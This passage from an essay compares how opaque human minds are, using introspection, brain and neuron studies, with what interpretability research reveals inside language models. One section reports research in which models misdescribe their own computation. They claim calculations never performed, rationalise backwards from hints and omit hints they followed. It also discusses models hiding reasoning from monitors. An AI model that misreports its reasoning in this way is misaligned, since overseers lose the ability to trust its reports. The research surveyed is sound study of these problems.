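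Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own behaviour much as they would explain a stranger's, by applying general theories about what affects people. The explanation is right when the theory happens to fit. The predictions of students who had never read the description are good evidence for this, because those students could not have been remembering its effect.

The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Each shopper also made only one choice and never saw what she would have chosen if the pairs had been in a different order, so only someone who could compare many shoppers could see the effect.

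*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds that the position of the stockings is a cause of the decision, while introspection is about the process of deciding. A shopper might correctly report that she felt each pair in turn and that the last seemed softest, without knowing that any pair would have seemed softest in that position. The distinction is fair, but people are still unaware of something important about their own judgement.

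### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to catch people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the one the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

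People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including the swaps they claimed afterwards to have noticed raises the figure to no more than 26 per cent. They explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some cited a feature that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman praised the other woman's dark hair. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports the same effect with jam and tea. People noticed no more than half the swaps, even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

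The experiments show that a sincere and fluent explanation can be an invention, but not that most explanations are. A person who has just pointed at a photograph has good reason to trust that it is the one she receives, and few people would remember in detail how they chose between strangers' faces for an experimenter. A few participants evidently kept some memory of their real reasons, because they gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn.

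### When thinking aloud is reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, explain why people can report some of their mental processes accurately but not others. On their model, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, the small store of information a person has in mind at any moment. If an experimenter asks about something that never entered this store, people have to infer an answer. Reports should therefore be most reliable when people think aloud during a task or describe specific thoughts immediately afterwards. They should be least reliable for general questions about motives, and for processes such as recognising a face or using an automatic skill.

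Ericsson and Simon cite a study by Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell, who analysed an experiment in which people stated a rule before placing each card in a pile. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, people put the card where they had said they would. Ericsson and Simon also point out that Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can know their plans, what they are attending to and the intermediate results of their thinking. The model predicts that people can report these things, so the two papers disagree less than they first appear to.

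Thinking aloud became less popular partly because somebody had to transcribe and label every recording by hand. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated this work and analysed recordings of 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Given 2, 3, 5 and 9, someone might say, "Nine minus five is four, two times three is six, four times six is 24." The recording shows which steps the player tried and in what order, but not why the player thought of subtracting five from nine first. In Ericsson and Simon's model, this is because the results of each step reach short-term memory, but the process that suggested the step does not.

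Speaking could also change the thinking it is supposed to reveal. Across 94 comparisons with nearly 3,500 participants, people who simply voiced their thoughts did about as well as people who worked in silence. In one exception, *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes* (Fox and Charness, 2010) found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a standard test of abstract reasoning with visual patterns.

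*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence for self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each with nine features, such as size or traffic noise. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and correlated them with each person's reported weights. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for homes.

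Participants might have worked out their weights by looking back at their own choices, as an outsider could. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person to estimate the weights accurately. The participants' own reports still explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as these estimates did for homes, and five times as much for films. Participants were less good at naming the method they had used to combine the features. Between 35 and 47 per cent got it entirely right, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

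These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people know little about their own minds. But the participants had a list of clearly labelled features and knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. These are excellent conditions for self-report, whereas someone who suddenly sees the rule behind a puzzle has no such list to work from.

### Brain regions for reasoning and for language

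Brain scans can show activity that people can't report. John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, identified a set of regions at the front and sides of the brain that become more active when almost any task gets harder, whether it involves arithmetic, remembering locations or ignoring a distraction. He calls them the multiple-demand system. In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 people with brain injuries and found that more damage to this system went with a larger loss of fluid intelligence. Damage to language regions did not predict the loss.

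The brain's language regions are surprisingly separate from those used for other demanding tasks. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues located the language regions in each participant by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during strings of nonsense words. These regions responded little or not at all to arithmetic and other demanding tasks, even though some of them lie right next to parts of the multiple-demand system.

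Evidence from brain injuries also supports this separation. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men whose injuries had destroyed most of their grammar. They could not reliably distinguish "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man", but they could still tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve sums with brackets. Adults can evidently do some structured reasoning without working language. But the men had learned arithmetic before their injuries, so the result does not show that a person could learn it without language.

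These findings count against the view that reasoning is just silent speech, but they don't explain how people reason. Each point in a typical brain scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons over several seconds, and activity in a region may reflect solving the problem, holding its parts in memory or just staying focused.

Duncan proposes, more specifically, that the system divides a problem into parts and attends to the right part at the right time. In 2017 he and his colleagues gave people puzzles resembling Raven's Matrices in which several features changed at once. People with low scores on fluid intelligence made many errors, but almost everybody did well when the layout led them to work on one feature at a time. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in dividing the problem up. How the brain finds a useful division is still unclear.

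Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, warn against assuming that finding a part explains what it does. Scientists knew for a long time which circuits were involved in processing speech, but they understood the role of each much better once they had a theory of the steps that turn sound into words and could look for those steps in the brain.

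### Neurons that carry rules

Recordings from single neurons give more direct evidence about abstraction. In 2001 Jonathan Wallis, Kathleen Anderson and Earl Miller trained monkeys to compare two pictures. Under one rule, the monkey had to respond if the pictures matched, and under the other, if they differed. A signal at the start of each trial indicated which rule applied. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fired more under one rule than the other, regardless of the pictures and the type of signal. The monkeys could also apply both rules to pictures they had never seen.

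Other neurons track position in a sequence. Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues reported in 2024 on mice that learned to visit four places in a repeating order to collect water. The researchers then changed the places but kept the four-step loop. Experienced mice could go straight from the fourth place back to the first without having made that journey before, so they had learned the loop and not just a set of routes. Neurons in the frontal cortex tracked the mouse's progress toward its next goal, regardless of the distance.

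Similar evidence comes from people who already had electrodes in their brains to treat epilepsy. Hristos Courellis and colleagues gave them a task in which the correct responses to a set of pictures sometimes all switched at once. A person who understood this could notice one switch and infer the others. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the pattern of activity that distinguished the two sets of responses generalised from some pictures to others, but only in sessions where people made this inference successfully.

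These results show that brains contain abstractions, meaning states that stay the same across cases that share a rule or structure. The experimenters chose the rules, though, and the monkeys practised them for months. The recordings show a neuron representing "same" or "different" once the animal has learned the rule, but they reveal much less about how an animal works out the rule, or how a person who sees three coloured grids comes up with an idea that nobody has taught her.

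### Words in the head or patterns of activity

Researchers also disagree about what form these abstractions take. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that thoughts have parts arranged in a structure belongs to a wider theory called the language of thought, which Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum defended in *The Best Game in Town* (2023). They argue that the mind uses symbols that stay the same when they change roles, combine into something like a subject and a predicate, and work with logical operations such as "not" and "or". They don't claim that people think in English.

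Some of their evidence comes from babies, who could not have borrowed such a code from speech. In a 2018 experiment by Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues, one-year-olds watched a cup scoop up one of two toys whose visible tops looked identical. The babies then saw which toy was left over, and they looked longer if the cup turned out to hold the wrong toy, as though they had reasoned that it held one toy or the other, and not the one left over. But a baby might also do this by keeping track of two toys and two places, without any symbol for "or" or "not".

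The rival view is that the mind works with distributed patterns, in which many neurons together represent each idea and each neuron helps represent many ideas. In support of this view, neurons in the prefrontal cortex often respond to mixtures of features. Lake and Baroni's network is also evidence that systematic behaviour is possible without built-in symbols.

It is hard to decide between the two views from behaviour alone. In 2021 Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people and baboons to find the odd one out among six shapes. People found this much easier when the other shapes were regular, such as squares, but regularity hardly helped baboons. An image-recognition network accounted for the baboons' results but not the people's. The researchers concluded that people describe shapes to themselves in symbols such as "parallel" and "right angle". In 2024 Declan Campbell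 and colleagues reported that larger networks trained on far more data showed a humanlike preference for regular shapes.

The two views may not even be incompatible, because a distributed pattern can contain separable parts. In 1990 Paul Smolensky described a general method, and a tiny version needs only two artificial neurons. Let John be the number 3 and Mary the number 5. Let the role of lover be the pattern (1, 1) and the role of loved one be (1, −1). Multiplying each person by their role and adding the results gives:

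- John loves Mary: 3 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1) = (8, −2)
- Mary loves John: 5 × (1, 1) + 3 × (1, −1) = (8, 2)

Half the sum of the two activities always gives the lover, and half the difference gives the loved one, although neither neuron stands for John. For (8, −2), these are 3 and 5. A scientist who recorded the two neurons without knowing this method would see a distributed pattern and miss the structured thought it encodes.

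It is therefore still an open question whether the parts explain what the brain does next. If they do, some later process should read out the lover in the same way, whoever the lover is. There are hints of this for language. In 2015, Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene found that when people read sentences like "the truck hit the ball", one patch of the temporal lobe carried information about what did the hitting, and a neighbouring patch carried information about what was hit. Nobody has shown anything comparable for a whole chain of abstract reasoning.

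### The worm and the microprocessor

The nematode worm *C. elegans* is a reason to doubt that more detailed data alone would explain the human mind. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Biologists have since explained some of the worm's behaviour in detail, such as how it backs away from a touch on the head, but they still can't predict everything it will do from the map.

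One reason is that a wiring diagram shows where neurons touch but not how strongly, or in which direction, one affects another. Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded. Their results, published in 2023, often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on distant cells. The same wiring can therefore produce different behaviour when, for instance, the worm is hungry.

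Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether a complete record of connections and activity would be enough to understand a system. They used a chip that engineers already understood, the processor of an early Atari games console. With a perfect simulation of its 3,510 transistors, they could record every transistor and remove any of them. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

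Removing 1,565 of the transistors, one at a time, made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 prevented all three games from starting. A few hundred mattered for some games but not others. These do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game happened to need when it started up, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any of them is specific to Donkey Kong. Some transistors switched on at rates closely related to the brightness of the latest point on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A method for finding which regions influence which others identified some connections correctly and missed others.

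Jonas and Kording found plenty of structure, but nothing like an engineering textbook's account, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, by John Krakauer and colleagues, calls the outcome sobering because a flow chart of the chip's operations already existed and the experiments failed to recover it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to neuroscientists, who try to design tasks that isolate one mental operation. Jonas and Kording concede that the removals would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single sum. Brains also differ from chips, for example in being able to reorganise after damage, but most of the differences make brains harder to understand. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a brain divides into a hierarchy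 of modules, as a chip does.

### Larger maps and simulations

Maps of neural wiring now cover far more cells than the worm's did. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million connections. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in that volume while the mouse watched videos. They found that neurons with similar responses tended to connect to each other, even over fairly long distances. In October 2025 another group released a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons.

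In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used an earlier map of a female fly's brain to simulate it, treating every neuron as the same simple unit. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted many of the other neurons involved in feeding. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body that walked, groomed itself and fed. People had chosen which brain signals would trigger which movements, and separate software worked out the details of each step, so the result was less like a copy of a fly than the videos suggested.

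For mammals, the largest effort is a simulation of the whole mouse cortex that the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers ran on the supercomputer Fugaku in late 2025. It had about nine million neurons and 26 billion connections. The project showed that a model of that size could be run, but the model did not reproduce any mouse behavior.

Even a perfect simulation would still need to be explained, as the Atari chip did for Jonas and Kording, though it would be much easier to experiment on than an animal. Wiring maps have been most useful where scientists already had a theory to test. For example, a fly keeps track of which way it is facing with a ring of neurons, in which a patch of activity moves around as the fly turns. Theorists had proposed circuits of this kind in the 1990s. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman observed the moving patch in 2015, and later maps showed connections that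 could move it around the ring. This explanation covers all three of Marr's levels: the problem of knowing one's direction, the procedure of shifting a single patch, and the cells that do it.

### In what sense the mind is a black box

Researchers can observe some of what happens in the human mind between a question and its answer. People can report many of their intermediate thoughts, and reaction times can distinguish one procedure from another. Injuries show which abilities can survive the loss of others, and electrodes can detect a rule while an animal is using it. Vannacci's contrast, which treats only the mind as opaque, underrates this evidence. Some of the remaining limits are practical, since nobody can record every neuron in a living human brain or remove neurons one by one.

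The human mind is a black box in the sense that nobody can state the procedure by which people form a new abstraction. In the ARC puzzle where the top and bottom objects disappear, for example, a psychologist can explain why a person sees objects and not just coloured cells, and can predict that she will find the puzzle easy. A brain scan would probably show activity in her multiple-demand system, and she can say which rules she considered. But no one can yet explain how the idea of "top and bottom" occurred to her, or write a program that solves such puzzles by the same steps and for which the same ones are easy and hard.

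## What can be seen inside a language model

Anyone with a copy of a language model can read every weight, pause the calculation at any point and run it again with one number changed. This access does not reveal the procedure that the network has learned, just as complete access to their Atari chip did not give Jonas and Kording an explanation of how it worked.

One reason, Keller and Eisenmann note, is that training sets the billions of weights automatically, so it is hard to say what any one of them is for. A researcher sees only numbers such as −0.0132, the strength of one connection. Training does not require different functions to be kept in separate places, so one step of the procedure may be spread over thousands of weights that also do other things.

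### Reading a state and changing it

The simplest tool for looking inside is a probe, a small formula that tries to read a fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of thousands of places and recorded the activations *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. They then fitted a formula of the form

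latitude ≈ *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*,

and another for longitude. Applied to places they had left out of the fitting, the two formulas produced a recognisable map of the world.

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, some of the Atari chip's transistors followed the brightness of the screen without helping to set it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, add that several descriptions of a situation may be readable from the same activations, and a probe can't show which of them the network relies on.

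Changing a model's internal state is a stronger test than only observing it. Researchers run a model on two texts, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as their explanation predicts. If it does, those activations help produce the answer.

Even then, they may have found a part without learning what it does. Vilas and colleagues warn about this problem, citing research on a GPT model in which knowing which layers carried a fact did not mean that changing those layers was an effective way to edit it.

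### Features and circuit tracing

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The likely reason is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Two neurons can represent three concepts, for instance, if each concept has its own pattern of activity:

- rabbit: (1, 0)
- Texas: (−0.5, 0.87)
- rhyme: (−0.5, −0.87)

A researcher can check for a concept by multiplying its pattern by the current activity, neuron by neuron, and adding the results. If only Texas is present, the total is about 1 for Texas and −0.5 for the other two. If Texas and rabbit are both present, the total for each falls to 0.5, so the signal gets weaker as more concepts appear at once. The second neuron is part of the patterns for both Texas and rhyme, so it would confuse anyone who studied it alone.

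Researchers therefore look for the patterns, which they call features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a substitute for part of the network that has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. For example, a feature that responds to Houston, the Alamo and the Lone Star flag would be labelled "Texas".

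Circuit tracing then follows the features through the model's layers. Software calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token, and discards the small contributions. The remaining contributions form a diagram of the steps that led to one particular answer.

The diagram describes the substitute model, which does not exactly match the original. The diagram also does not explain why the model's attention goes where it does, although that can be an important part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues treat each diagram as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or boosting features in Claude itself.

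### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Memorising the answer from a similar sentence could have produced the same output.

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", so its answer evidently depended partly on the Texas step. The diagram also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both a shortcut and two-step reasoning.

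Some features also work across languages. When the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same features in all three languages to represent smallness and opposites, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English sentence, the model gave a synonym in all three languages. However, they had to boost the new features to six times their usual strength, and a network altered that much may not behave as it usually does.

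The model also planned its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there produced a line ending in "habit", but suppressing them at other positions had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it, such as the "like" that introduces the comparison with a rabbit.

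In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or their features miss some of its plans. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan, which makes the result more convincing.

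The model's answer depends on a Texas feature even though the sentence never mentions Texas. This is evidence against the parrot description, which implies that nothing inside a model represents what the text is about. But naming capitals and writing rhyming couplets are easy tasks with familiar words.

### Symbols for an abstract rule

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B, a 70-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2024, problems made of random words, so knowing which words usually occur together was no help. A typical problem would be "hat cup hat, key rug key, pen sun", which the model should complete with "pen". In other problems the last two words matched, as in "cup hat hat". In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues had used rules like these, with made-up syllables, to argue that seven-month-old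 babies learn abstract rules.

The model got 95 per cent right. Yang and colleagues traced its success to three groups of attention heads, which are the units that carry information from one position in the text to another:

1. In early layers, some heads mark each word by its role. The last "hat" in "hat cup hat" gets the mark "same as the first", whatever the word is.
2. In middle layers, other heads use the marks in the examples to predict which role comes next.
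3. In late layers, a third group finds the word that has this role in the unfinished example, here "pen".

To test the first step, the researchers used pairs of problems in which the same word had different roles. "Hat" comes last in both "hat cup hat" and "cup hat hat", but it matches the first word in one and the second in the other. They copied activations for the last word from one problem to the other and measured the effect with the score

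*s* = (new − old, after copying) − (new − old, before copying).

"Old" is the strength of the model's preference for the original answer, and "new" is its preference for the answer under the other rule. Suppose "pen" starts at 9 and "sun" at 2, and copying changes them to 3 and 8. Then *s* = (8 − 3) − (2 − 9) = 12, a large shift towards the other rule. Disabling the heads with the highest scores quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Disabling low-scoring heads reduced it to zero only when almost all of them were disabled.

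This is a procedure for using an abstract rule, described step by step and tested by intervention. It is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn said a mind needs, although nobody designed it into the network. The marks keep some trace of the particular word, so they are not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why a problem's subject matter affects how well models reason, and that the brain may process symbols in a similarly approximate way.

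Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied where such a procedure comes from by training small networks, with the settings of the 2019 model GPT-2 Small, on the same kind of task. They then swapped the internal marks for the two roles and counted how often the answer switched to the other rule. The answer almost never switched in networks trained on 200 examples, but always did in those trained on 100,000.

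One experiment varied how reliably a word indicated its role. If every word always had the same role in training, a network could learn the roles word by word and ignore the pattern. Networks trained this way still scored near 100 per cent on new problems of the same kind, but swapping the marks had almost no effect on their answers. When no word indicated its role, swapping the marks changed 98 per cent of answers. Two networks can therefore score equally well even if only one uses the abstract rule.

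The design of the network mattered much less. Even a simpler kind of network with no attention heads developed the marks when its training was varied enough. To apply the rule, the small Transformers started with the same kind of step as Llama, but then rearranged their internal representation of the two remaining words instead of using the other two groups of heads.

### Adding by two routes

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other finds the last digit from a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

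Parts of this method are quite general, although critics could call it a patchwork of tricks. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and lists of references. In one reference, the model had to give the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The volumes count from 1959, so the answer was 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model answered 1998. Using the same last-digit rule for sums and journal volumes is abstraction in the ordinary sense. The procedure isn't the one in schoolbooks, but children also mix memorised answers with counting.

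### Planets without Newton's law

In a more worrying case, Vafa and colleagues trained a Transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, each recorded as a series of planetary positions. The model predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Newton explained such orbits with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

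*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*².

To see whether the network had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet. A network that already represented masses and distances in a usable form should have learned to do this easily. Its predictions were poor. When software searched for a formula that matched them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance. The same method recovered the correct law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

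The network therefore predicted well without a single law it could use for a related task. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to how Vafa and colleagues presented the data. They cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so the network started with no information about which intervals were close together in space. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

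They also varied how many past positions the network could see. Two are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time step *t*

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × *t*²,

and gravity determines the acceleration. Probes of a network that saw only two positions could read off the force almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.999). In a network that saw 100, they could read off the force less accurately (about 0.9), but the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (about 0.998). That network had apparently learned something like Kepler's description of orbits, which came before Newton's explanation, and it made more accurate long-range predictions than the other.

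A network that has not learned Newton's law may therefore still have learned a real regularity. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they wanted and chose the two-position limit to suit it. They also kept the sun's mass constant, which made the task easier than the original. Their evidence comes from probes, which show that the force can be read from the network, but not that the network uses it in its calculations.

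Research on the board game Othello has produced a similar disagreement. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that a small Transformer trained only on lists of moves contained a readable record of the board. When they altered that record, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so the network was using the record. Vafa and colleagues tested whether such knowledge transfers to new tasks. They assigned each board an arbitrary yes or no, trained networks on a few of these labels, and checked whether the networks gave the same answer for move lists leading to the same board. A Transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.703 out of 1, no better than an untrained one, which scored 0.708.

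The two results are compatible if the network tracks the board well enough to predict legal moves but can't readily use that information for anything else. When Vafa and colleagues had a network write out the board, it often made mistakes that didn't change which moves were legal. All these networks are tiny and were trained on only one subject, so they show what can go wrong with learning by prediction rather than what today's largest models have learned.

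### What models say about their own reasoning

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but its features had computed the sum by the usual two routes. The model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people. It learned to add separately, and nothing in its training forced its explanations to match its method. People also sincerely give reasons for their behavior that had no effect on it.

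A model that writes out its steps before answering is in a better position, because the later steps can depend on the earlier ones. Anthropic traced cases where the written steps matched the model's internal computation and cases where they didn't. When Claude was asked for a calculation involving the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was finding the square root of 64, and the features for that step were active. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When the question included a wrong hint, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

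In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something important. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

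A model can follow a hint without writing out any steps, so it can easily leave the hint out of its written reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued later that year that models find it much harder to hide their reasoning on tasks they can't do without writing out the steps. This may change as models improve. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor.

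### Tests of introspection

A model might also be able to report on its internal states directly. Jack Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the activity pattern associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. In some successful trials, it reported the injected thought before writing anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred this from its own words.

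In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activations, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word and make up a reason for it. The model apparently checked its earlier states, and a planted state could mislead it much as swapped photographs misled people in the choice-blindness experiments.

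This ability is unreliable. Ely Hahami and colleagues found in late 2025 that a much smaller Llama model also named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time, but did badly when they asked in other ways, such as multiple choice. It often correctly reported how strong an injection was, which suggests that it detected a disturbance more easily than it identified the concept.

Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues adapted a test of self-knowledge that Morris had used with people choosing homes. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to make choices using random weights, such as a high weight on natural light and a low weight on noise. The model was never shown the weights in writing, but it could report them with some accuracy. Practice at reporting also made it more accurate on other choices. The model might have inferred the weights from its own preferences, as an observer could, so this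 is weaker evidence of direct access than Lindsey's experiment.

### States that a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) proposes that a small part of a model's activity has a special role in deliberate reasoning. The idea comes from global workspace theory, according to which most of what the human brain processes stays local and automatic, while a little of it becomes available to many processes at once, such as speech, planning and memory.

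The researchers found this part of the activity with a tool called the Jacobian lens. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how much an internal state affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. The lens therefore picks out concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. They call these states the J-space.

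According to Anthropic, a concept in the J-space can serve many purposes. Once "France" is there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more demanding abilities. Fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly don't depend on the J-space.

Part of the resemblance to a workspace follows from the method, because a tool that looks for states that affect words will find states that a model can report. It is more impressive that the model also uses those states in silent reasoning, since the way they are defined doesn't guarantee this. The two systems also work differently. According to workspace theory, signals travelling back and forth between distant brain regions keep a thought active, whereas a Transformer computes each token in a single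 pass through its layers.

Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory, examined the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey, and the Anthropic team changed its report partly in response, so their commentary is closer to a referee's report than to an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download, a useful check because outsiders can't inspect Claude. It also notes that the findings don't show whether Claude has experiences. For the question of intelligence, it matters more that the model seems to use the same internal concept for several kinds of task.

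### How much remains unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for these prompts the diagrams leave out most of what the model did. The examples show that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes reasons in two steps or plans a rhyme, but not how often.

Different explanations can also fit the same network. Suppose a network outputs yes when exactly one of two switches is on. It could check that at least one is on and that they are not both on, or it could check whether the first is on without the second or the second without the first. Both procedures give the right answer in all four cases, so only the network's internal states could show which one it uses. Even those may not be enough. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues listed the possible explanations of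 very small networks trained on logical functions like this one, and found that several incompatible explanations passed the usual tests.

Larger networks leave more room for competing explanations, and each explanation takes longer to check. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. A reasoning model can write thousands of words before it answers.

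## What opacity on both sides does to the comparison

Nobody traces circuits in a new neighbour's brain before deciding that she is intelligent. She works out why the boiler keeps cutting out, and that is enough. The parity argument asks for machines to get the same treatment:

1. We credit other people with intelligence because of their behaviour alone.
2. Some machines now behave in the same ways.
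3. So we should credit those machines with intelligence too, or admit to a double standard.

Turing made an early version of this argument in 1950. He imagined a critic who says that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By that standard nobody could be sure that other people think either, and Turing observed that we usually avoid this problem by adopting the polite convention that everyone does. Chen and colleagues rely on the same idea when they ask us to judge a language model as we would judge a new colleague.

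The weak point is the word "alone". We know a good deal about a new neighbour before she says anything about the boiler.

### Two ways to infer another mind

In 1865 the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed that we believe other people have minds because they resemble us. When something happens to my body, a feeling follows, and then I act. Other people have bodies like mine and act like me, so I infer that they have feelings in between too. The usual objection is that this generalises from a single case, like judging every house in a street after visiting one.

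Biology makes the objection less serious. Houses on a street may have different builders, but people have very similar genes, which produce very similar brains, and damage to the same brain region tends to cause the same kind of loss. One person is therefore a fair guide to others.

A language model has no neurons, childhood or evolutionary history, so the inference from likeness gives us almost no reason to think it is intelligent. That inference is one of our two reasons for crediting people with intelligence, but its weakness here isn't evidence that the model lacks intelligence.

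The other reason is inference to the best explanation, which doesn't depend on a shared body. People credit octopuses with some intelligence because octopuses solve problems such as opening a jar, although our last common ancestor with them lived more than 500 million years ago and had nothing like either brain. People can credit a machine with some intelligence on the same grounds.

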